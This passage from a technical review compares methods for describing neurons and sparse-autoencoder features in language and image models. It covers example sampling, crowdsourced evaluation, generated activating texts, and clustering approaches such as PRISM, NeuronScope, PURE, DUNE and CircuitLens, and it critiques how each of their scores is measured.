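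No sampling rule helps much when the texts that activate a feature share no simple pattern. For example, one feature in layer 32 makes the model produce words about reputation, but its description scored only 0.6 on detection. For such features, Paulo and colleagues described how the model's output changes when they increase the feature's activation. Sampling also can't restore context that the 32-token excerpts cut off.

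### Testing explanations over the whole activation range

Oikarinen and colleagues asked people rather than models to judge explanations, using neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Rather than check only a neuron's top images, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept over a whole dataset:

ρ = average of *āᵢ* · *c̄ᵢ* over all images *i*

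Here *aᵢ* is the activation on image *i*, and *cᵢ* indicates whether the image contains the concept. The bars mark values standardized by subtracting the average and then dividing by the standard deviation.

Labelling all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 180 has a more than 80% chance of including none of them.

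They therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often but gives them less weight in the average. An image is informative if the product *āᵢ* · *c̄ᵢ* is far from zero. The activation is known, and SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives a rough estimate of the concept value. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all images, so that any image can be picked. An image that is ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. They estimate that this cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

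The raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also got roughly 23% of labels wrong in a trial with known answers. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine three ratings per image with a prior estimate of whether the concept was present. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered five explanation methods and 100 neurons in each classifier, with 180 images for each explanation.

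Oikarinen and colleagues report results for two kinds of prior, one that uses SigLIP's estimate for each image and one that assigns the same low probability to every image. The table averages the scores over the two classifiers.

| Explanation method | Correlation, SigLIP prior | Correlation, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
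| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first with both priors. It fits a neuron's activations with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, although the crowdsourced test allowed only one concept per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think it won because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models and often produce detailed descriptions, but both methods focus on highly activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this focus made the descriptions too specific, and add that their quality varied a lot between neurons.

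This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the five methods differ in much more than the activations they use. INVERT arguably also uses the whole range of activations, since it chooses the label that best separates images by activation, but it came third at best.

SigLIP may also have helped Linear Explanations win, because the tested version learns from SigLIP's labels and SigLIP also supplied the prior for the ratings. With the uniform prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 0.067 to 0.016 and is not statistically significant for either classifier. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), had the same winner with half as many images and two raters per image, but it also relied on SigLIP.

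All the correlations are low, partly because one concept can't describe a polysemantic neuron. In an automated test on ResNet-50, the score of Linear Explanations rose from 0.241 to 0.377 when it could use several concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues expect top examples to work better for SAE features, which tend to have fewer meanings than neurons. The small detection gap that Paulo and colleagues found for SAE features is consistent with this.

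### Current practice

In a November 2026 paper on the diagnostic tool DECODE, Kim and colleagues took each feature's activating examples from Neuronpedia, divided them into four quantiles by activation strength and picked five from each. The quantiles cover only the examples Neuronpedia provides, so they may not match the feature's activations over a whole corpus.

Only one of DECODE's three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, received these 20 examples. DECODE took the GPT-4o mini and Gemini descriptions from Neuronpedia, and those were based on different inputs. Agreement among the three is therefore somewhat better evidence than if they had all read the same texts. But when they disagree, the cause may be the choice of examples rather than the feature or the explainer.

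Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed each explainer a mixture of up to ten top examples and five from each quartile. Their paper is mainly about how a few extremely large activations distort the training and evaluation of SAEs, but they also had language models describe the features. For the invented feature, this mixture would contain about 12 texts on legal Latin, 4 on chess and 14 with no clear pattern. The top examples make the main pattern easy to see, and the others give the explainer a chance to notice other patterns. Each example ended at the target token and included up to 32 tokens before it, which left out irrelevant later text.

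Delisle and Tan also ran the harder test that Paulo and colleagues had suggested, which uses inactive texts on which a similar feature is active. With Qwen as explainer, Mistral as judge and randomly chosen features from ordinary SAEs, average scores for the eight models were between 0.72 and 0.83 against random inactive texts and between 0.64 and 0.71 against the harder ones. Many descriptions therefore identify the general subject without distinguishing a feature from similar ones. Delisle and Tan didn't compare their mixture with other sampling rules, so it is unclear whether the top examples helped.

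### Generating text instead of searching for it

All of these rules select from existing texts. A text outside the corpus may activate a feature more strongly than any text in it, and the best examples in the corpus may activate the feature only incidentally.

One alternative is to optimise a prompt. Methods such as GCG start from arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swap one for another, using gradients to find swaps that bring the model closer to a target. If the target is a feature's activation, the optimised prompt can activate the feature more strongly than any text in the dataset, but it is often hard to read. The search is also slow because it starts again for every feature.

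De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write such texts directly. Producing 64 texts this way took about 1/82 of the computing time that GCG needed for one target. The generator starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. Its input is a direction *v* in the space of that model's activations, such as the direction an SAE uses to detect a feature. It first learns from pairs of directions and texts, then from a reward:

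*s*(*v*, *x*) = maxₜ cos(*v*, *hₜ*(*x*))

Here *hₜ*(*x*) is the vector that the original model computes at token *t* of the generated text *x*. The reward is high if at least one token produces a vector that points in nearly the same direction as *v*. The feature doesn't need a label, and anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it.

They tested the generator on 512 features of an SAE that it had not seen in training, and compared the activations its texts produced with the highest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

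| Generated texts per feature | At least one activates the feature | At least one exceeds the corpus maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 31% |
| 64 | 94% | 46% |

Most failures were on rare features. For the rarest quarter, eight texts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other three quarters.

### Choosing generated texts for diversity

Strong activations did not produce good descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues showed 16 texts per feature to an explainer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and measured how well its descriptions worked on new corpus texts. They compared the 16 corpus texts with the strongest activations, each from a different document, with three selections from the same 64 generated texts.

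The first selection was the 16 texts with the strongest activations. The program built the other two for diversity, starting from one text and repeatedly adding the text that differed most from those already chosen. One version compared the words in the texts, and the other compared the vectors that the original model computed for each text.

| Texts shown to the explainer | Detection | Activating texts accepted | Inactive texts rejected | Features scored |
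|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus, strongest 16 | 0.810 | 71% | 91% | 506 |
| Generated, strongest 16 | 0.680 | 38% | 99% | 456 |
| Generated, diverse by words | 0.694 | 40% | 98% | 444 |
| Generated, diverse by vectors | 0.690 | 40% | 98% | 449 |

The detection score here is the average of the two percentages, so the generated texts scored lower entirely because of recall. Their descriptions were accurate but narrow. For one feature, the strongest generated texts were variations on "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds". The explainer's description of this template scored 0.62. The corpus texts also covered disease genes and a cancer drug, and the explainer used them to write a description of reports of scientific findings in general, which scored 0.88. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose this feature from those where corpus text scored clearly higher.

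Descriptions based on the generated texts matched 27 percentage points fewer of the weakest activating texts than the corpus descriptions did, and 29 points fewer of the strongest. If they were narrow only because the generated texts activate the features so strongly, they should mainly miss weak activations. The texts they miss must therefore differ from the generated ones in pattern as well as in strength. This fits De Schamphelaere and colleagues' hypothesis that all 64 generated texts tend to show one side of a feature, in which case choosing 16 of them for diversity can't recover the other sides.

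It is unclear whether choosing for diversity helped at all. A paired comparison would take the features scored under both rules, subtract one score from the other for each feature, and average the differences. This removes the effect of some features being easier to describe than others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the strongest generated texts with corpus texts this way and found the generated texts 0.132 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.123 to 0.143. They did not make a paired comparison for the diverse selections.

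The diversity scores are averages over different sets of features, because the explainer refused to describe some features and the refusals depended on the texts it saw. Most refusals were for rare features, which tended to score low, so a rule with more refusals could get a higher average just by leaving out difficult features. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues counted every refusal as a chance-level score of 0.5, the advantage of choosing by words fell from 0.014 to 0.008. Just testing the corpus descriptions on a second draw of texts lowered their average from 0.810 to 0.797, although that draw also covered fewer features.

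The advantage of corpus text is much larger, but the test favours it. The test texts came from a corpus too, and the 16 corpus examples contained about 1,020 tokens in total, compared with about 545 for the strongest generated ones. The corpus examples were also the strongest available, so the experiment doesn't show how a sample from the whole activation range would have done.

Which description is better also depends on its use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts activate a feature, and the acceptance rates in the table hold. The corpus description would match 71 of those 100 texts, but also about 870 inactive ones, so fewer than 8% of its matches would be right. The description from the strongest generated texts would match only about 38 of the 100 and about 140 inactive ones, so about 21% of its matches would be right. Both would probably produce fewer false matches on ordinary text, because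 half of the inactive test texts were near misses. A researcher who wants to know everything a feature responds to would still prefer the first description, and one who wants few false matches might prefer the second.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the reward, which depends only on how well each text matches the direction and not on how much it differs from the others. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. Eight texts from the generator scored 2.2 on average, and eight corpus texts scored 2.9. A language model that first read 16 corpus texts and then wrote eight new ones scored 3.4.

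## PRISM: grouping examples to find several patterns

Even with carefully chosen examples, a single description of a feature that activates on both legal Latin and chess notation will probably be vague or incomplete. PRISM sorts a feature's activating texts into groups and describes each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on neurons and SAE features in four language models.

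### From 1,000 excerpts to five descriptions

PRISM takes its texts from C4 and cuts or pads each one to 512 tokens. It then works in three steps.

1. It calculates the feature's average activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts, it picks 1,000 at evenly spaced percentiles.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns each excerpt into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into five clusters. It places five centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters settle.
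3. An explainer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster and writes a short description of what they share.

Ranking texts by average activation gives different results from ranking them by the pivot token's activation. An activation of 10 on a single token raises the average of a 512-token excerpt by about 0.02, while an activation of 0.5 on 100 tokens raises it by about 0.1. PRISM therefore tends to select texts in which the feature is moderately active throughout.

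Brackets show the explainer where the feature was active, but they mark every token whose activation is positive and in the top tenth for the excerpt, which can be 51 tokens. The prompt also includes instructions to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts, which makes it harder to explain a feature that responds to one particular word.

Kopf and colleagues' main example is feature 3815, a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had listed it as possibly monosemantic (having a single meaning). PRISM's descriptions of it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns". Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to several distinct concepts.

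The three descriptions could also all come from a neuron that responds to "a" in certain contexts, since "a week" and "a dozen" are quantities and "I had a great time" is a personal experience. If minimal examples from every cluster contained only "a" and the word before it, the clusters would differ only in topic.

### Measuring how much the descriptions differ

PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs of descriptions, with *s*₁ to *s*₅ as their vectors:

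cos(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*) = *sᵢ* · *sⱼ* / (|*sᵢ*| |*sⱼ*|)

A low score means that the descriptions differ, which suggests a polysemantic feature. This is the opposite of what the score's name implies, and the paper once mistakenly treats a low score as a sign of a single meaning.

The score matters because PRISM makes five clusters for every feature, even one with a single pattern. The five descriptions of a single-pattern feature should be nearly the same, and for one feature, almost all of them did mention units of time. But if the explainer describes five different subjects instead of what the clusters share, the score makes the feature look polysemantic.

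For Llama 3.1 8B, a feature's descriptions were often hardly more similar to each other than five descriptions taken at random from other features. Kopf and colleagues suggest that these descriptions are more diverse. The explainer may also have found no real pattern and described whatever the texts happened to be about.

To compare the score with human judgement, one co-author labelled the clusters for six features without seeing PRISM's descriptions, then rated each feature's coherence. The paper reports a high correlation with the automatic score but gives no figure. Since the annotator worked from PRISM's clusters, the agreement supports the descriptions but provides little evidence about the clustering.

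### Testing each description

To test a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that contain the described concept. The language model under study then processes these texts and 1,000 control texts, and the experimenter records the feature's average activation on each. *A*₀ is the set of control activations and *A*₁ the set for the concept texts. Two scores compare them:

AUC = number of pairs with *a* < *b* / (|*A*₀| · |*A*₁|), for *a* in *A*₀ and *b* in *A*₁

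MAD = (mean of *A*₁ − mean of *A*₀) / standard deviation of *A*₀

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random concept text activates the feature more than a random control text, so 0.5 is chance level. MAD (mean activation difference) also reflects how much more strongly the concept texts activate it.

The formulas are correct with these labels, which come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps them, calling *A*₀ the concept texts. Suppose the control activations are 1, 2 and 4, and the concept activations are 3 and 5. The concept activation is higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83, and MAD is 1.09. With the labels swapped, AUC would be 0.17 and MAD would be −1.18, and better descriptions would get lower scores.

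Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with two existing sets of descriptions, GPT-Explain and Output-Centric. Bills and colleagues produced GPT-Explain with GPT-4. The Output-Centric descriptions also use information about how a feature affects the model's output. Each comparison covered 60 features, 20 from each of three layers, except for GPT-2 Small, which had 59.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE | Gemma Scope SAE |
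|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 / 2.98 | 0.71 / 1.24 | 0.57 / 6.01 | 0.54 / 5.26 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 / 1.24 | 0.52 / 0.09 | 0.51 / 1.31 | 0.43 / 2.98 |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 / 1.19 | – | – | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 2.09 | 0.58 / 12.24 |

*AUC / MAD.*

PRISM's best description won clearly on both sets of neurons. On the SAE features, it tied with Output-Centric on AUC for GPT-2 Small and lost on both scores for Gemma Scope. The MAD values for SAE features, with standard deviations of up to 41, vary too much to rank the methods.

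Kopf and colleagues take the results as evidence that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE features. The scoring may explain part of the difference. An SAE feature that is active on only a few tokens hardly changes the average over a long text. The feature may also be exactly zero on many texts of both kinds, and the AUC formula in the paper counts a tie against the description. If the code does the same, ties could explain why PRISM's average AUC on Gemma Scope is below chance even though its MAD is positive.

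### The advantage of five attempts

On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's best description scored 0.21 higher than GPT-Explain's. But PRISM had five attempts, and the best was chosen using the same score that the table reports. Its average description scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's 0.64.

Taking the best of five descriptions raises the score even when all five are useless. With ten concept texts and 1,000 controls, the AUC of a useless description has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from chance alone, so the best of five would average about 0.61.

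Two sanity checks on GPT-2 XL give a more direct estimate. In one, Kopf and colleagues replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random ones, clustered them randomly and shuffled the brackets. In the other, they kept PRISM's descriptions but assigned them to the wrong features.

| Check | AUC, best of five | AUC, average | MAD, best of five | MAD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 | 2.98 | 1.24 |
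| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.52 |

Shuffled descriptions score close to chance on average, but the best of five scores 0.65, slightly above GPT-Explain's single description. PRISM's 0.85 is well above the shuffled score, so its descriptions do contain information about the neurons. A fair comparison would also use the best of five descriptions from GPT-Explain, or would choose PRISM's best description with one set of generated texts and score it with another.

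No such check was run on Llama. PRISM's average AUC on Llama was 0.52, the same as for shuffled descriptions on GPT-2 XL, so much of PRISM's lead over Output-Centric there could come from having five attempts.

Neither check shows whether the clustering helps. Testing this would require dividing the same 1,000 strongly activating excerpts into five groups at random and describing each group. If those descriptions scored just as well, the benefit would come from asking the explainer five times.

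The scores also don't measure whether PRISM captures several patterns, which is its main purpose. For the feature that responds to legal Latin and chess, one good description of the Latin would be enough for a high best-of-five score. A test of coverage would count how many new activating texts match at least one of the five descriptions, and check that inactive texts match none.

### Five clusters, sorted by topic

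A fixed number of clusters will split some patterns and merge others. One of PRISM's descriptions for GPT-2 XL lists teriyaki chicken wings, haemorrhoid treatments, the health benefits of avocado and the identification of reptile parasites, among other things. Either the cluster behind this description mixes several patterns, or its excerpts share something the explainer missed.

A more serious problem is that the embedding represents the meaning of a whole excerpt, while the feature may respond to a single word. Suppose a feature responds to "however", and its excerpts are about cooking, football and software. PRISM would probably put these excerpts in separate clusters, although the same word activates the feature in all of them. It could also put excerpts with two different triggers into one cluster because they all come from court reports.

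Some descriptions mix trigger and topic. One for GPT-2 Small describes function words, such as conjunctions and prepositions, in texts about preparing food, announcing achievements or describing products. Kopf and colleagues also noticed that Gemini tended to add context where the human annotator named only the concept.

Carter and colleagues avoided this when working with beer reviews by reducing each review to a few important words before grouping. PRISM could similarly embed minimal examples, or at least a short window that ends at the pivot. Two later methods change what goes into the clusters, and both let the number of clusters vary.

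### NeuronScope: clustering statements about a neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters pieces of draft descriptions instead of texts. GPT-4o first reads a neuron's top examples and writes several drafts that include every plausible pattern. It then splits the drafts into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'."

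An embedding model turns these sentences into vectors. An algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups vectors that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones, without needing a preset number of clusters. Liu and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to two sentences. The sentence nearest the centre of each cluster becomes that cluster's description.

GPT-4o then tries to improve each description in up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight versions, and the one with the highest simulation score goes forward.

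This largely avoids grouping by document topic, because each sentence is already about what activates the neuron. But the clusters can contain only patterns that GPT-4o identified. If the chess notation doesn't appear in any draft, clustering can't recover it. Clustering may also leave out a pattern that appears only once in the drafts, as an isolated point.

Liu and colleagues studied four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rounds of improvement raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all twelve layers. The final averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

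The only scored comparison is between NeuronScope with and without these rounds, so it doesn't test whether several descriptions work better than one. Selection may also explain part of the improvement, as with PRISM's best of five. NeuronScope can try up to 40 versions of a description, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the final score comes from texts that weren't used to choose among them.

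Some of the separate meanings describe the same pattern at different levels of detail. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, an earlier method's description was about US cities such as Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Pullman, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Rolla is a town with a university, so the first description falls within the second, and both fall within the third. The earlier description may well be the most accurate of the four.

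Another example suggests that patterns can get lost. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, the first draft was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final descriptions are all about programming code, and none mentions calculation. Three of them concern comments or the "#" symbol that often starts one. So PRISM can use too many clusters for one pattern and still miss another.

### PURE: clustering by what caused the activation

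An experimenter can also compare examples by how the network produced each activation, rather than by their content. A neuron adds up contributions from units in the layer before it. If it responds to both dogs and mazes, different units should supply most of the total in each case. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to separate the different meanings of single neurons in image classifiers.

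They took the 100 images that activated each neuron most and calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed:

*Rᵢ* = *Aᵢ* · ∂*Aₖ*/∂*Aᵢ*

Here *Aᵢ* is the earlier unit's activation and *Aₖ* is the neuron's. The derivative is the rate at which *Aₖ* changes with *Aᵢ*. Each image has a list of contributions from earlier units, and k-means groups the images by these lists, usually into two clusters. For one neuron in ResNet-50, one cluster showed lipstick and the other wild boar.

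The comparison method clusters images by the activations of the whole layer, which has the same weakness as embedding a whole excerpt. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, two images could seem very different because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. The contributions depend less on such differences, because each earlier unit counts only as much as it affects this neuron.

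Dreyer and colleagues compared the clusters by cropping each image to the part that mattered and measuring visual similarity with CLIP, a model that relates images to text. PURE separated the images better than whole-layer activations did in all three networks and for every number of clusters from two to five.

PURE didn't completely remove the influence of subject matter. When many of a neuron's images came from one class, such as lacewings, their contributions could be so similar that it put that class in one cluster and everything else in the other.

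CLIP can also separate images that activate a neuron for the same reason. One neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills, but CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills. PRISM's polysemanticity score would probably have the same problem, since descriptions of dogs and windmills have little in common.

### DUNE: smaller examples and a variable number of clusters

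*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) developed PURE's idea further. An example in DUNE is a single patch or location in an image, so a dog and a violin in the same photograph can go into different clusters. DUNE clusters these examples with HDBSCAN instead of k-means, and turns each cluster into a working part of the network, called a subunit.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on three earlier units.

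| Patch | Activations of the earlier units | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 0, 1 | 6, 0, 1 | 7 |
| Violin | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 6, 1 | 7 |

The total is the same for both patches, but the contributions are different, so DUNE can separate them. It gives the weight on the first unit to a dog subunit and the weight on the second to a violin subunit. The third unit contributes equally to both patches, so DUNE splits its weight evenly between the subunits. The dog subunit has weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit has 0, 3 and 0.5. On the dog patch they produce 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 7. The network's output therefore stays the same, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations it replaces.

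Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and compared several ways of dividing up its neurons. Their coherence score measures how similar a unit's top 100 images are in the model's representation. Their prediction score is the correlation, as a percentage, between the unit's activation and a prediction based on a single concept.

| How the units were made | Coherence | Prediction |
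|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Weights split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Contributions, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 |
| Activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 |

Splitting weights at random hardly helped, so DUNE's advantage doesn't come just from having more units. PRISM lacks a comparable check.

The methods in the last two rows come closest to clustering by meaning, because they group patches that the model represents similarly. They have the highest coherence, but the coherence score uses the same representation that produced the clusters. Their prediction scores are lower than those of the contribution-based methods. That difference favours clustering by cause, although the activation-based versions also construct their units differently.

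HDBSCAN, which lets the number of clusters vary, raised coherence by about 12 points compared with k-means on the same contributions, but lowered prediction by 1.5. PRISM's fixed number of clusters may therefore be a smaller problem than its choice of what to cluster.

Bağcı and colleagues also tried DUNE on two small language models. Here the units were the numbers a feed-forward block outputs, not the neurons in its hidden layer. The main test was on layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M.

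| Test (%) | Original units | DUNE | Best SAE or transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do descriptions predict where the unit is active? | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Do descriptions predict how strongly? | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Can a judge spot the passage that doesn't belong? | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |

In the last test, a judge model has to pick out the one passage of five that isn't activating, so guessing would score 20%. DUNE scored barely above that. When only passages above 75% of a subunit's maximum counted as activating, its score rose to 38.3%, though the best SAE scored higher, at 42.6%. The subunits seem fairly coherent at high activations, but their weaker activations are much harder to interpret.

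Unit 139 in this layer shows how much a single description can leave out. The explainer described the original unit as responding to text about software development and troubleshooting. DUNE divided it into 24 subunits, and the published descriptions of eight of them include font styles, the Middle East, academic discussions of whiteness, and dates in system logs. These descriptions don't identify the input tokens responsible for the activations; CircuitLens adds that information to this kind of clustering.

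The unit may not have 24 meanings either. HDBSCAN's results depend on the minimum cluster size, and Bağcı and colleagues chose their settings to produce about as many units in total as the SAEs had, which was 25 for each original unit.

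## CircuitLens: keeping the tokens that caused the activation

CircuitLens groups a feature's activating texts by the parts of the network that produced each activation, as DUNE does with image patches. It also cuts each text down to the tokens that contributed most, so the explainer model reads a few words instead of a whole text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) introduced CircuitLens together with WeightLens, which looks for single tokens that activate a feature without any context. Both methods need transcoders, and most of the experiments used transcoders for Gemma-2-2B.

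### How an activation splits into contributions

A transcoder feature has two lists of numbers. Its encoder determines how strongly it activates on a token, and its decoder is what it adds to the token's vector when it is active. Every layer adds its output to that vector, so the vector that reaches a later feature is a sum of everything the earlier layers added. The later feature multiplies the whole sum by its encoder, which is the same as multiplying each part separately. An earlier feature on the same token therefore contributes

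*z* × (*d* · *e*)

where *z* is the earlier feature's activation, *d* is its decoder and *e* is the later feature's encoder. Only *z* depends on the text. If *d* · *e* is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2, in this text or any other.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced this calculation and explained why it fails for SAE features. A signal from one SAE feature to a later one has to pass through the neurons of a feed-forward block, and its effect depends on which neurons are active in that text. Finding that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one text therefore doesn't show whether it would do so in another. A transcoder replaces the block, so the connection has a fixed weight.

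Information from earlier tokens arrives through attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. The contribution of an earlier token *s* to a feature on token *t*, through one head, is

*α*(*t*, *s*) × ((*W*ᵀ*e*) · *r*(*s*))

- *α*(*t*, *s*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token *s* when it is working on token *t*.
- *r*(*s*) is the vector for token *s* just before that layer.
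- *W* is the head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head copies from *r*(*s*) and how it changes it.
- *e* is the encoder of the feature being explained. Multiplying it by *W*ᵀ (*W* with rows and columns swapped) gives the direction in *r*(*s*) that would activate the feature through this head.

A token needs both attention and relevant content to contribute. If a head gives "glass" a share of 0.3 and the second factor is 10, "glass" contributes 3. A comma with a share of 0.6 and a second factor of 0 contributes nothing.

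Intermediate layers can also change a contribution before it reaches the feature. CircuitLens follows *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) in treating the attention shares and the model's rescaling of its vectors as constants for the given text, so the contributions still sum to the total.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much the contributions reveal by interpreting features without reading any text. One feature in GPT-2 small activated at 11.91 on token 37 of a hidden text. Features for semicolons contributed strongly on that token. Through attention, a feature for years contributed from token 36, one that seemed to represent surnames from token 35, and one for an opening parenthesis from token 31. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations. When they then looked at the top examples, these included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

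### From 100 sentences to one description

CircuitLens automates this kind of analysis, although its explainer model does see the important tokens.

1. It samples 100 activating sentences for a feature.
2. For each sentence, it calculates the contributions to the activation on the pivot token. It keeps the outliers, judged by their z-scores (the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations).
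3. It masks every token except the pivot and those with an outlying contribution through some attention head.
4. It groups the sentences by which earlier features and heads contributed.
5. GPT-4o-mini describes each group from the masked sentences, then merges the descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

To sample the sentences, the program divides a feature's activations into 20 bins. Each activation in a bin of *n* gets a weight of 1/*n*^0.9, so activations in sparsely filled bins are more likely to be picked. Golimblevskaia and colleagues call these quantile bins, but true quantile bins would hold equal numbers of activations and so give them all equal weights. The bins presumably cover equal ranges of activation instead, in which case a bin with 100 times as many activations as another supplies only about 1.6 times as many examples. For the invented feature that responds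 to legal Latin and chess, 20 examples drawn this way from four bins would include about five from each bin, almost the same as sampling each band equally.

The program splits the corpus into single sentences beforehand, so a feature that depends on something in the previous sentence will appear without its cause or not appear at all.

In the masked text, one symbol marks a gap of one to three tokens and another marks a longer gap. CircuitLens prompts GPT-4o-mini to treat the snippets as raw strings first, looking for repeated words, punctuation and word endings before considering meaning. The model can also answer that it found no concept. PRISM instead prompts for overarching concepts and forbids quoting.

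Merging the descriptions loses some of the benefit of the grouping. A feature with four patterns ends up with one sentence covering all of them, and testing that sentence can't show which of the four patterns was described wrongly.

### Grouping by shared contributors

CircuitLens measures how alike two sentences are with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a feature activates on "wine" in these invented sentences.

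| Sentence | Contributors |
|---|---|
| A: "She spilled a glass of wine" | drinks, containers, accidents, head 3 at distance 2 |
| B: "He ordered a bottle of wine" | drinks, containers, restaurants, head 3 at distance 2 |
| C: "They shared a glass of red wine" | drinks, containers, colours, head 3 at distance 3 |
| D: "The walls were dark wine" | colours, buildings, head 3 at distance 1 |

A and B share three of the five contributors that appear in either one: drinks, containers and the head at distance 2. Their similarity is therefore 3/5 = 0.6. A and C share two out of six, which gives 0.33. Head 3 finds the container in both, but a contributor includes the distance between the two tokens, so distance 2 and distance 3 don't match. Neuron to Graph's patterns also fix the distance, and a mismatch there is worse because it prevents any prediction. Here, A and C can still be grouped through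 their other contributors. C and D share only colours, for a similarity of 1/6, or 0.17.

CircuitLens clusters the examples with DBSCAN, though its appendix names HDBSCAN, the related algorithm that NeuronScope and DUNE use. It sets a maximum distance of 0.7 between neighbours and a minimum of three examples. If distance means 1 minus the similarity, two sentences are neighbours when their similarity is at least 0.3. A, B and C would then form a cluster, and D would be an outlier.

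Before clustering, the program drops contributors that appear in too few of a feature's sentences, but it keeps those that appear in nearly all of them, which could be a problem. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found three dense, hard-to-interpret features among the contributors for most sentences, both for a feature that responds to colours and for one tied to medical text. Two sentences that share only these three contributors, and have three others each, have a similarity of 3/9 = 0.33, which is enough to make them neighbours.

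Researchers can also use the contributors to check what a cluster means. The medical feature, number 612 in layer 21, often activates on common words such as "and", "our" and "in", which reveal little alone. Features for limbs and joints contributed to one of its clusters, features for dashes to another, and features for medicine and abbreviations to a third. In the first cluster, the feature also helped the model produce the name of a body part as the next word, such as "knee" after "flexion in".

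The average number of clusters per feature varied between layers.

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Clusters per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

Layer 0 has almost no earlier network to produce different contributions, so a single cluster is expected there. Golimblevskaia and colleagues interpret layer 7's average of 4.5 clusters as clear polysemanticity. But they report that their settings often split a feature with one meaning into narrower groups, so the averages count groups of contributors at one setting rather than meanings. For the colour feature, a distance of 0.7 gave one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, and left out white flowers and a grey mouse. A distance of 0.8 put them all in one cluster, which the researchers found clearer.

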